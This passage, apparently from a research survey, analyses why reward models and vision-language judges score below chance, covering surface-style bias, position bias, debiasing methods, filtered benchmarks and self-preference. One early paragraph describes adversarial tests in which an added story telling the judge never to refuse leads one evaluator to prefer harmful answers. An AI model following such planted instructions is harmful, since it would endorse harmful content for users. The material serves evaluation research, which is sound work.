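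When code is appended, both answers contain the same two pieces of code in opposite orders. A model that can't identify which piece would run should score about 50 per cent, and three of the seven low scores, between 47 and 49, are consistent with that. But three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B scored between 13 and 21 per cent. They usually gave the higher score to the answer with the correct code at the end, where it never runs, perhaps because they give more weight to the end of an answer.

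The right answer to the harmful requests is a refusal, but the added story includes an instruction never to refuse. Self-taught-evaluator almost always chose the harmful answer to these requests, although it was the least affected by the misleading comments. It may have judged how well each answer followed the story, which would be an inverted criterion like those in the previous section.

Paraphrasing had a smaller effect. It reduced the Skywork 8B model's accuracy from 91 to 75 per cent, which is still well above chance, so a developer who tested only paraphrases would miss the reversals.

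### Training for similar scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer in a training set, HelpSteer2, which contains quality ratings instead of pairs. For an answer y with rating s and paraphrase y′, they minimised

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

The first part makes the score match the rating, and the second makes the answer and its paraphrase get similar scores. They set α to 10, which puts heavy weight on consistency. For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases simply added as extra rated answers.

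| Test section | Training | Unaltered pairs | Altered pairs | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points |
| Chat Hard | Paraphrases as extra data | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 points |
| Chat Hard | Similar scores required | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 points |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 points |
| Safety | Similar scores required | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 points |

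*From Wu and colleagues. Some drops differ by 0.1 from the other columns because of rounding.*

The repair almost halved the drop on Chat Hard, but this overstates the benefit because 4.2 of the roughly eight points came from a lower score on the unaltered pairs. The score on the altered pairs rose by only 3.6 points. The repaired model scored lower on both altered and unaltered safety pairs, so its smaller drop there was not an improvement. Accuracy on altered pairs rose by 4.3 points on ordinary chat and 3.2 on reasoning.

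On Chat Hard, the repair barely reduced the drop caused by paraphrasing, from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Nearly all the improvement was on other changes, where the drop fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The method also doesn't directly address the problem on RM-Bench, because Llama-3-70B was told to keep the original style when paraphrasing.

### Reweighting the training pairs

If a model learns its bias from the training pairs, giving some pairs more weight and others less should reduce it. Wang and colleagues did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B:

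1. They trained the model normally on 74,508 preference pairs.
2. They sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model that still fitted the data well.
3. For each training pair, they measured whether the versions that fitted it better also did better on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons of RM-Bench.
4. They calculated a weight for each pair, aiming for a lower loss on Hard and a higher loss on Easy.
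5. They retrained the model from the start with these weights. If a weight was negative, they swapped the winner and loser of that pair. This happened to 5.3 per cent of pairs.

The measure in step 3 is a covariance:

influence = −Cov(loss on the test comparisons, loss on this pair − average training loss)

A negative value means giving the pair more weight should reduce the loss on the test comparisons. Using these values doesn't require deciding in advance which surface feature is responsible.

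The Hard score rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent, while Easy fell from 87.6 to 73.6 and Normal from 70.6 to 69.1. The model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. On RewardBench 2, a separate test, it lost 1.4 points. The Hard score for chat rose from 29.9 to 65.9 per cent, but mathematics rose only from 21.4 to 35.2 and code stayed at 29, both still below chance.

One serious side effect was that Easy accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. These pairs teach the model not to refuse needlessly, but they also look like evidence that longer answers are better, and their average weight had fallen to 0.27. Restoring their weights to 1 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on Hard.

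Setting separate targets for each subject also protected these requests, but the Hard score rose only to 52.6 per cent, and chat, mathematics and code all stayed below 50. This version lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

The measurements took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target needs another full training run. The weights can be reused for related models. The weights raised the Hard score by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure their effect.

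Developers can also add training pairs instead of reweighting existing ones. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) add pairs of equally good answers and train the model to treat them as ties. When tied answers differ in length, any bonus for length increases the loss. They found that adding only the most useful ties helps about as much as adding a larger number at random.

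### Changing the model's activations at inference

Another approach saves compute by changing a trained model's internal activations while it scores an answer, instead of retraining it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SteerRM* with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They collected 500 pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted and one plain, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted version. They then set the ten strongest to zero whenever the model scored an answer. Most of the candidate features were in the early layers, where a model processes surface details.

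The method raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gained 9.2 points on Hard but lost 5.0 on Easy and 0.8 on Normal. That gain would raise the 46.6 per cent that Liu and colleagues measured on Hard to about 56 per cent. The method needs no retraining, but it requires a suitable autoencoder for the base model. It also targets formatting, so it may do little when a short answer is compared with a longer one in plain text.

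Shinoda and colleagues instead find the individual neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with any of five surface features, including length, bold type and exclamation marks, and replace their activations with the median value. They compare this method with two ways of correcting the final score for length. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, and the other estimates from data how scores vary with length and subtracts that effect.

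| Reward model | Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM 2B | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM 2B | Neurons set to median | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| GRM 2B | Fixed length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Neurons set to median | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Estimated length effect removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

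*Accuracy on RM-Bench, from Shinoda and colleagues.*

Changing the neurons barely lowered accuracy on Easy, but it also had little effect on Hard, where both models stayed below 50 per cent. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the setting chosen for FsfairX altered too few neurons, less than 0.1 per cent of them. The fixed length penalty helped both models more and slightly raised their overall accuracy. Removing the estimated length effect gave FsfairX the highest Hard score in the table, but it overcorrected, so that FsfairX favoured the plainer answer and was right on only 59.6 per cent of the Easy comparisons.

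## Vision-language judges comparing answers, images and videos

When a judge compares two answers about an image, it may miss the detail that decides which is better. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, give an example in which a user asks what a photograph shows. One answer correctly describes a dog whose orange leash is attached to a bench. The other adds that the bench is inscribed "WATSON BOWL", though the photograph shows no such inscription. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the correct answer when the text was in English. With the same text in French, it chose the other answer and praised it for identifying the inscription.

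A judge that misses the visual detail scores below chance only if it relies on the text and the wrong answer reads better. Missing the detail doesn't push its score below chance if it picks at random or by position instead. If a judge is always right when it detects the detail, but right only 20 per cent of the time when it relies on the text, it must detect the detail in more than 37.5 per cent of pairs to score above 50 per cent.

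Many vision-language judges have scored far below 50 per cent on VL-RewardBench, largely because its makers kept pairs that small models got wrong. Some judges also score very low on a set whose items were not selected this way, where the right answer to a question about a person is "unclear". Judges score above or close to chance on long videos and on the outputs of computer-vision methods.

### How VL-RewardBench chose its pairs

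Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *VL-RewardBench*, collected 1,250 pairs of written answers to questions about images. In 749 pairs the issue is hallucination, where an answer describes something the image doesn't show. Another 183 contain general requests, and 318 require reasoning about mathematics or college subjects. The researchers chose the hallucination and general pairs as follows:

1. They took pairs from five datasets that already had preference labels.
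2. Four small models, including Qwen2-VL-7B, judged each pair three times with the answers in random order.
3. They kept the 3,785 pairs on which all four models were wrong by majority vote.
4. They checked these by hand and discarded about three quarters, for reasons such as a wrong label, two wrong answers, or a difference only in style. This left 932.

The reasoning pairs did not go through this filter. Commercial models wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them.

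Li and colleagues collected five verdicts per pair from each judge, with the answers in random order, and scored the majority verdict. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o scored 65.4 per cent according to the abstract and 65.8 per cent according to the detailed results.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
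| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.7% | 34.5% | 58.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| Pixtral-12B | 35.6% | 25.9% | 59.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | 28.3% |

*Accuracy, from Li and colleagues. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models that selected the hallucination and general pairs.*

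Selecting pairs this way lowers the expected score, as it did on LLMBar. Qwen2-VL-7B's score of 19.1 per cent is not very informative, because the model was used to choose the pairs. Pixtral-12B was not used in the selection but still scored 25.9 per cent on hallucination, so it makes many of the same errors as the small models. But when Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the same kinds of task, the Gemini models scored above 95 per cent. All 16 judges scored above 50 per cent on the unfiltered reasoning pairs, but 15 of them scored below 50 per cent on the general pairs.

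Luck would move a guesser's score on 749 pairs by only about two points, so it can't explain the below-chance hallucination scores between 19 and 35 per cent. These judges usually chose the wrong answer on the selected pairs, but they might not do so on ordinary ones. GPT-4o's 49.1 per cent on general requests is at chance level.

Majority voting made some of the weak judges worse. Going from one verdict per pair to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6, while GPT-4o gained 2.4 points with seven verdicts. Extra votes should hurt a judge that is more likely to pick the wrong answer than the right one on most pairs.

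### Whether judges fail at seeing or at reasoning

Li and colleagues conclude that the judges' main weakness is perception, not reasoning. They labelled the hallucination and general pairs by the kind of mistake in the wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was wrong on 67.9 per cent of pairs that depended on whether an object was present, and Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 80.9 per cent of pairs that depended on recognising something, such as text or a place. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8 per cent.

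This comparison is unfair because perception pairs entered the set only if four models had misjudged them, a condition that did not apply to reasoning pairs. Even so, some judges did better on the hallucination pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored eight points higher on them than on reasoning. In more recent tests by Laskar and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 73.4 per cent on hallucination and 68.5 on reasoning, while GPT-5 scored 83.6 and 87.7. Perception errors are common on this test set, but finding out whether they are more common than reasoning errors would require selecting both kinds of pair in the same way.

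### When the right answer is "unclear"

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected 5,211 pairs without selecting the ones that judges got wrong. The best judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were right on 72 per cent overall. In 508 of the pairs, the user shows a picture of a person and asks a question such as whether the person is rich or poor. The right answer is "unclear", because appearance alone isn't enough to tell, and the wrong answer makes a guess.

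LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 20.1 per cent on these pairs, Llama 3.2 11B 20.9 and Molmo-7B 34.8. All three scores are too far below chance to be bad luck, since random guessing has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. Aria, another open model, scored 46.1 per cent, which could be bad luck. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so position bias would have pulled the scores towards 50.

No detail in the picture answers the question, so the judges did not overlook one. They may have favoured the more definite answer, like the text judges that kept choosing the helpful answer when the user wanted an unhelpful one. Or they may have believed that the person looked rich. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

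Stronger models mostly avoided the error. GPT-4o scored 74.8 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.5. Llama 3.2 scored 20.9 per cent with 11 billion parameters and 52.0 with 90 billion. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that weak models can do worse than guessing on tasks involving bias or negation, and that only larger models overcome this.

### Newer judges, in 25 languages

Laskar and colleagues translated both of these test sets into 24 other languages, and the translated VL-RewardBench is part of their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two accuracies. In English, GPT-5 scored 81.7 per cent on VL-RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 55.5 per cent, well above the 39.5 per cent that the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B scored in 2024, although the prompts were different.

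Some recent judges still score below 50 per cent on VL-RewardBench, but most of those do better on the set that wasn't filtered.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.0% | 61.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.7% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.9% | 48.3% |

*Average accuracy over 25 languages, from Laskar and colleagues.*

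Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored between 35.8 and 42.8 per cent on VL-RewardBench in every language. Laskar and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, but about 98 per cent of its outputs had the right format, so formatting errors do not explain the below-chance scores. The result is specific to that test set. Flash-Lite seems to have inherited, or learned independently, many of the mistakes that the four small models made in 2024, which are exactly the mistakes the filter selected for. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-32B evidently do not make them, since they find VL-RewardBench the easier of the two test sets.

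Language mattered less than the choice of judge. GPT-5 scored between 80.6 and 82.5 per cent in every language. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68.8 per cent but fell to 62.0 in Kazakh, the language in which most judges scored lowest. Translation quality may explain part of such a drop, because weaker translation lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's average to as low as 58.1 per cent.

Laskar and colleagues measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the original and reversed orders. On VL-RewardBench, InternVL-3.5-2B had a difference of 55.9 points and an average accuracy of 53.6 per cent, so it must have scored about 82 per cent in one order and 26 per cent in the other. In a single-order test, it could have looked either excellent or well below chance. Position bias was also worse in languages other than English, roughly doubling for the InternVL and Gemma families.

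A judge can be biased by position and still show only a small difference on this measure. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50 per cent in both orders, so the difference is zero. This may be why most of the open judges looked much less biased on the benchmark's other part, a set of chart questions, where InternVL-3.5-2B's difference was only 5.9 points.

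Length does not explain the low scores on VL-RewardBench, where the right answers are about as long as the wrong ones. Laskar and colleagues also report a "length bias", which appears to be the share of a judge's errors in which it chose the longer answer. It can't be a share of all pairs, because Qwen3-VL-32B's figure of 39 per cent is higher than its total error rate. For the open models it was between 34 and 43 per cent, so when they erred, they more often chose the shorter answer. On the chart questions it was between 50 and 71 per cent, so a preference for longer answers may have caused some of the errors.

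### Judges that look at the images but barely use the criterion

A judge can also compare images directly. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from computer-vision papers that show several methods' outputs side by side, such as depth maps, 3D models or edited photographs. In each of its 309 questions, the judge picks the best of two to four outputs on a named criterion, such as sharpness or surface accuracy. The label is the output claimed to be best in the source paper, which always comes from that paper's own method or a variant of it.

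Guessing would score 32.2 per cent, because many questions have more than two options. All 21 judges scored higher, from 39.8 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 68.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The labels are reasonable but not certain. Two people who didn't know the authors' claims chose the same winner as the authors on 62.5 and 68.2 per cent of the questions that both were willing to decide.

Vu and colleagues then changed the input for six of the judges. They replaced the outputs with blank white tiles in one test, and in another kept the outputs but asked only which was better overall.

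| Judge | Named criterion | Blank images | "Better overall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 31.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 30.4% | 52.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56.0% | 26.9% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 53.7% | 30.1% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.6% | 29.8% | 39.5% |

*Accuracy, from Vu and colleagues. Chance is 32.2 per cent.*

With blank images, every judge fell to about chance, so their normal scores depend on what the images show rather than on clues in the question. Gemma 4 31B scored a little low, at 26.9 per cent, partly because it declined to answer 7.1 per cent of the questions with blank images, which counted as errors.

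Without the criterion, the judges kept 86 to 97 per cent of their accuracy. This doesn't prove that they ignore the criterion when they have it. The output that is best on one criterion is often best overall, so even a careful judge could give the same answer with or without the criterion.

In a more direct experiment, Vu and colleagues took 538 other questions and replaced the criterion in each with an unrelated one. They tested two small Gemma 4 models and a judge they had trained themselves. Replacing the criterion changed 16 to 30 per cent of the answers, while only rewording the original question changed 10 to 15 per cent. None of the three models was more accurate with the original question than when asked which output was better overall.

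Such a judge would presumably score below chance wherever the named criterion and overall appearance favour different outputs. Suppose one of two depth maps looks better overall, but the other preserves thin structures better. If a judge picks the first map 80 per cent of the time when asked about overall quality and 70 per cent of the time when asked about thin structures, it is right only 30 per cent of the time on the second question. Vu and colleagues have not tested this, and their existing questions can't be used to test it because their own method always wins. They propose a new set of questions in which two criteria favour different outputs.

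The order of the options also affected the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same output in every order on 64.7 per cent of questions, and Gemma 4 E4B did so on only 20.4 per cent. Random guessing would do so on 13.8 per cent.

On ten questions, none of the 21 judges chose the output that the authors had labeled the winner. A median of 17 judges per question chose the same other output, far more than independent guessing would produce. Some of these labels may be wrong. The human raters saw six of the ten questions, and on four of those six at least one rater agreed with the judges.

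### Long videos

With a long video, a judge may never receive the part it needs. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested 17 judges on 630 pairs of answers about seven video collections, each about 100 hours long. A model wrote a correct answer to each question and then four worse versions, with visual errors that the transcript wouldn't reveal, such as a wrong colour or gesture. The paper kept only pairs that at least one of two open models got wrong, a milder filter than VL-RewardBench's. The judges saw 128 frames from the 64 half-minute clips that a search system ranked most relevant, along with the sound or a transcript.

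Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 75.4 per cent. Human annotators agreed with the labels on 93.0 per cent of a sample. Most of the small open models were near chance, and Gemma 4 E4B scored lowest, at 44.3 per cent. That is nearly three standard deviations below 50 if the pairs are independent, but many pairs share a question, and the lowest of 17 scores is likely to be low by chance, so the evidence that it is below chance is borderline. The longer answer is right in only 41.7 per cent of the pairs, so a judge that couldn't compare the answers but often chose the longer one could score in the mid-40s.

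Islam and Song also ran five judges again with the answers swapped.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 67.8% | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.2% | 13.2% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 37.3% | 15.2% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 35.1% | 15.7% | 49.1% |

*Four of the five judges, from Islam and Song.*

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 26B would score below 50 per cent under strict two-order scoring, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. Their weakness is position bias, as both chose the first answer about 70 per cent of the time. Neither systematically prefers the worse answer, since each was right on about 70 per cent of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped.

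Removing either the frames or the transcript lowered the judges' scores by two to seven points. Giving them only the two video segments that contained the evidence helped more consistently, raising Qwen 3.7 Flash from 67.5 to 73.6 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 59.5 to 63.9 per cent. Sharper images made little difference.

In about 61 per cent of 100 examined pairs that the four strongest judges got wrong, the search had not found the deciding evidence. In another 15 per cent, it found the right clip, but the sampled frames missed the moment. The judge misread a visible detail in only about 6 per cent. In 16 per cent, it had the evidence but reasoned wrongly, often because similar clips misled it. A judge that never receives the evidence can do little better than guess, which helps explain why scores on this test cluster around 50 per cent rather than far below it.

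### Training vision-language judges

Training on examples of judging can raise a model's score from well below chance to about chance. On VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues compared LLaVA-OneVision-7B with two versions that other researchers had trained as judges. The version that scores each answer separately gained 14.7 points, reaching 52.9 per cent, and the one that compares two answers gained 9.2 points, reaching 47.4 per cent.

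A later test may understate how well one of these trained judges, LLaVA-Critic-7B, compares answers. Laskar and colleagues measured its accuracy at 49.5 per cent, but only 69.3 per cent of its outputs had the required format. If all the others counted as errors, it was right on about 71 per cent of the pairs for which it gave a readable verdict.

Laskar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on their translated version of Multimodal RewardBench, then tested it on VL-RewardBench. The trained model scored 14 points higher than the untrained model when both gave only a verdict, and 10 points higher when the untrained model also gave a reason. The training pairs came from a different test set, so the gain was not just from memorising the answers.

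*VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained video judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One model wrote answers to match a given rating, from poor to good, and a second model rated them without being told the intended rating. If the two ratings differed, the answer went back for revision. The 7-billion-parameter judge beat general models of up to 72 billion parameters on three of four test sets. Judges that read only a written description of the video generally did worse than judges that saw it. But on the 100-hour collections, both VideoJudge models scored at chance level (48.3 and 47.8 per cent), and choosing relevant clips for them didn't help.

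Vu and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E4B on comparisons of computer-vision outputs, showing each question with the options in every rotated order. Accuracy on questions from unseen papers rose from 50.4 to 61.0 per cent. Training without the reordering raised it by only two points. Averaging the untrained model's probabilities over all the orders gave most of the same gain, but took nearly three times as many model calls. Training also reduced position bias. When the researchers moved every output along by one position, the untrained model chose the same position as before 54 per cent of the time and the trained one 28 per cent. But training did not make the model more responsive to the criterion, since replacing the criterion with an unrelated one changed fewer of the trained model's answers than of the untrained model's.

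## Judges that share the mistake they are asked to catch

On the 100-hour video collections, judges failed mostly because they never received the deciding evidence. A judge can also have all the evidence it needs and still pick the wrong answer, because it would have given that answer itself. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 30. The correct answer is 10, but a model that wrongly counts 1 as a prime gets 11. If the same model judges between 10 and 11, it will probably choose 11, regardless of which answer is shown first.

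Such a judge can still be accurate overall. Suppose it is right on 95 per cent of ordinary pairs, but on only 20 per cent of pairs where it would have given the wrong answer itself. If those pairs make up 5 per cent of a test set, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.91. If they make up 80 per cent, its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35. Its accuracy falls below 50 per cent once those pairs exceed 60 per cent of the set.

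Chen and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, on questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked the correct answer 92.4 per cent of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it picked that answer 86.2 per cent of the time, so it was right on at most 13.8 per cent of those pairs.

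The 86.2 per cent is an average over the seven rivals, and it probably overstates the problem. The figure was 100 per cent against five rivals, but these are weak models that rarely solve a problem Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each of those results must come from very few problems. Against the two stronger rivals it was about 50 per cent. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the average was 73.5 per cent, but the figure was only 20.7 per cent when GPT-4o had written the correct answer. A well-explained correct answer may be enough to change the judge's verdict.

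### JudgeBench pairs written by the judge

Tan and colleagues tested whether a model has more trouble judging its own answers. They built a second set of 270 pairs the same way as JudgeBench, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than GPT-4o, wrote both answers in each pair. Claude scored 64.3 per cent on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8 per cent on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6 per cent on its own pairs and 53.9 per cent on Claude's.

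The 44.8 per cent is probably not below chance, because a judge that flipped a coin in each order would score 25 per cent under JudgeBench's strict scoring. If Claude was an inverted judge on these pairs, it was wrong in both orders on more than 44.8 per cent of them, which leaves less than 10.4 per cent for contradictory verdicts and double ties. Even Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more consistent judges on the original set, contradicted itself more often than that.

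Strict scoring can't easily explain the 19.5-point fall, since it applied to both sets. The change in the mix of subjects can't easily explain it either, since Claude would have scored 63.8 per cent on the new mix if it had kept its original accuracy in each subject.

The selection of questions matters more. Each set keeps only questions that its writer sometimes gets wrong, so questions that Claude always gets right can appear in GPT-4o's set but not in Claude's. Claude's pairs also seem harder in general, since GPT-4o did slightly worse on them than on its own. A rough calculation separates the two effects. Claude led GPT-4o by 7.7 points on GPT-4o's pairs and trailed it by 9.1 on Claude's pairs, a swing of 16.8 points. If judging its own pairs lowers each model's score by the same amount, that amount is half the swing, or about 8 points, and the other 11 points of Claude's fall come from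 harder pairs. With only 270 pairs, these figures could easily be off by several points.

A judge's accuracy on JudgeBench is usually close to its accuracy at answering the questions. GPT-4o answered 54.6 per cent of the questions correctly and judged 56.6 per cent of the pairs correctly, and Claude scored about 64 per cent on both tasks. But Claude solved 88.1 per cent of the coding problems and judged only 64.3 per cent of the coding pairs correctly, so not every error on JudgeBench is a shared mistake.

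### Overrating models that make the same errors

Shared mistakes can also distort a ranking of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the second, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

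Kim and colleagues then graded models by treating the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key. This isolates the effect of shared mistakes, though it isn't pairwise judging. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A model got credit for repeating the judge's errors and lost credit for correct answers that the judge had missed.

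Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models' answers right when they match its own. A related model gets 78 of those 80 right. It also misses all 20 questions the judge misses, and on those it gives the judge's answer 97 per cent of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found for two closely related Llama models. The judge gives it a score of about 97. A better model gets 90 questions right, including 76 of the judge's 80, and gives the judge's wrong answer on about 4 of the 6 questions they both miss. The judge gives it about 80, and so ranks the worse model higher.

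### The dispute over self-preference

A judge may favour its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues used questions with known answers to distinguish this from unjustified bias. In MATH500 pairs where only one answer was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right about 97 per cent of the time. The figure can be this high despite the model's poor record on its own errors because it made so few of them.

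But a judge that picks its own wrong answer may not be favouring itself either. It may be unable to tell which answer is right because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this as follows:

1. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right.
2. They measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer, averaged over both orders.
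3. They replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the probability again.
4. They subtracted the second probability from the first. What remained was the extra preference for the judge's own answer.

| Judge and test | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
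| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 53.9% | 51.1% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |

*Average probabilities. The middle column is calculated from the other two, which come from Roytburg and colleagues.*

Across 37,448 comparisons, ordinary error on hard questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. A larger share remained for large judges, at about 31 per cent on MMLU for Qwen2.5-72B and 36 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Both judges assigned the wrong answer more than half the probability when they had written it, and less than half when another model had written it. This extra preference was enough to push their accuracy below chance on questions they had got wrong.

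The extra preference seems to depend on more than the final answer, perhaps on how the judge words or reasons through it. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent but less precise results when they repeated the test using only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's. This restriction addresses the objection that a replacement may contain a different mistake, which the judge finds easier to recognise.

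Other experiments from 2026 seem to disagree, partly because they control for different things. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models accept or reject single answers to medical questions about images, without telling them who wrote the answers. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the model had written it, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70 to 90 per cent of its own. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. But a model's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, whereas it may know the answers to some of the questions that other models missed. Much of the difference could therefore be the ordinary error that Roytburg and colleagues tried to remove.

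In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task without right answers. Self-preference disappeared when they hid who had made each selection. When they labelled selections of equal quality, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding names should remove this effect, but it can't remove an error that the judge would make anyway.

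Judges may also recognise their own writing without a label. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges just prefer text they find predictable, by comparing outputs that were equally predictable to the judge. Some self-preference remained among the most predictable outputs. It was clear on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no bias), and negligible on medical conversations, at 1.03. On the coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own.

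A judge can also favour answers from its own model family. The family's win rate with that judge is a poor measure of this bias, because a strong family's answers would often win even with an unbiased judge. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0 per cent of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4 per cent with the others. Yi's answers won 49.7 per cent of the time with the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent with the others. Each judge favoured its own family by 7.6 percentage points, but Yi's win rate of about half would not show this on its own.

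All four families showed such a preference, of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and it remained after a check against human verdicts. Adjusting for how predictable each answer was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent. A preference of this size can reverse the result between two models of similar quality, but it is too small to explain scores like LLaMA-2-70B's 32.6 per cent on LLMBar.

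### Why adding judges may not help

Majority voting helps when judges are usually right and make independent errors. If each of three independent judges is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

If three judges are each right 40 per cent of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 35.2 per cent of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 26.7 per cent of the time. If the judges always make the same errors, the majority vote is only as accurate as a single judge.

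| Correlation between errors | Each judge right 40% of the time | Each judge right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 0.5 | 39.2% | 60.8% |
| 0.95 | 40.0% | 60.0% |

*Accuracy of a majority of three, calculated with the model of correlated votes used in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.*

Voting can raise judges' overall accuracy while lowering it on the pairs they usually get wrong. Suppose three independent judges are each right on 90 per cent of easy pairs and 30 per cent of hard ones, and a quarter of the pairs are hard. A majority vote raises overall accuracy from 75 to 78.3 per cent but lowers accuracy on the hard pairs from 30 to 21.6 per cent, a drop that a developer who looked only at the overall score would miss.

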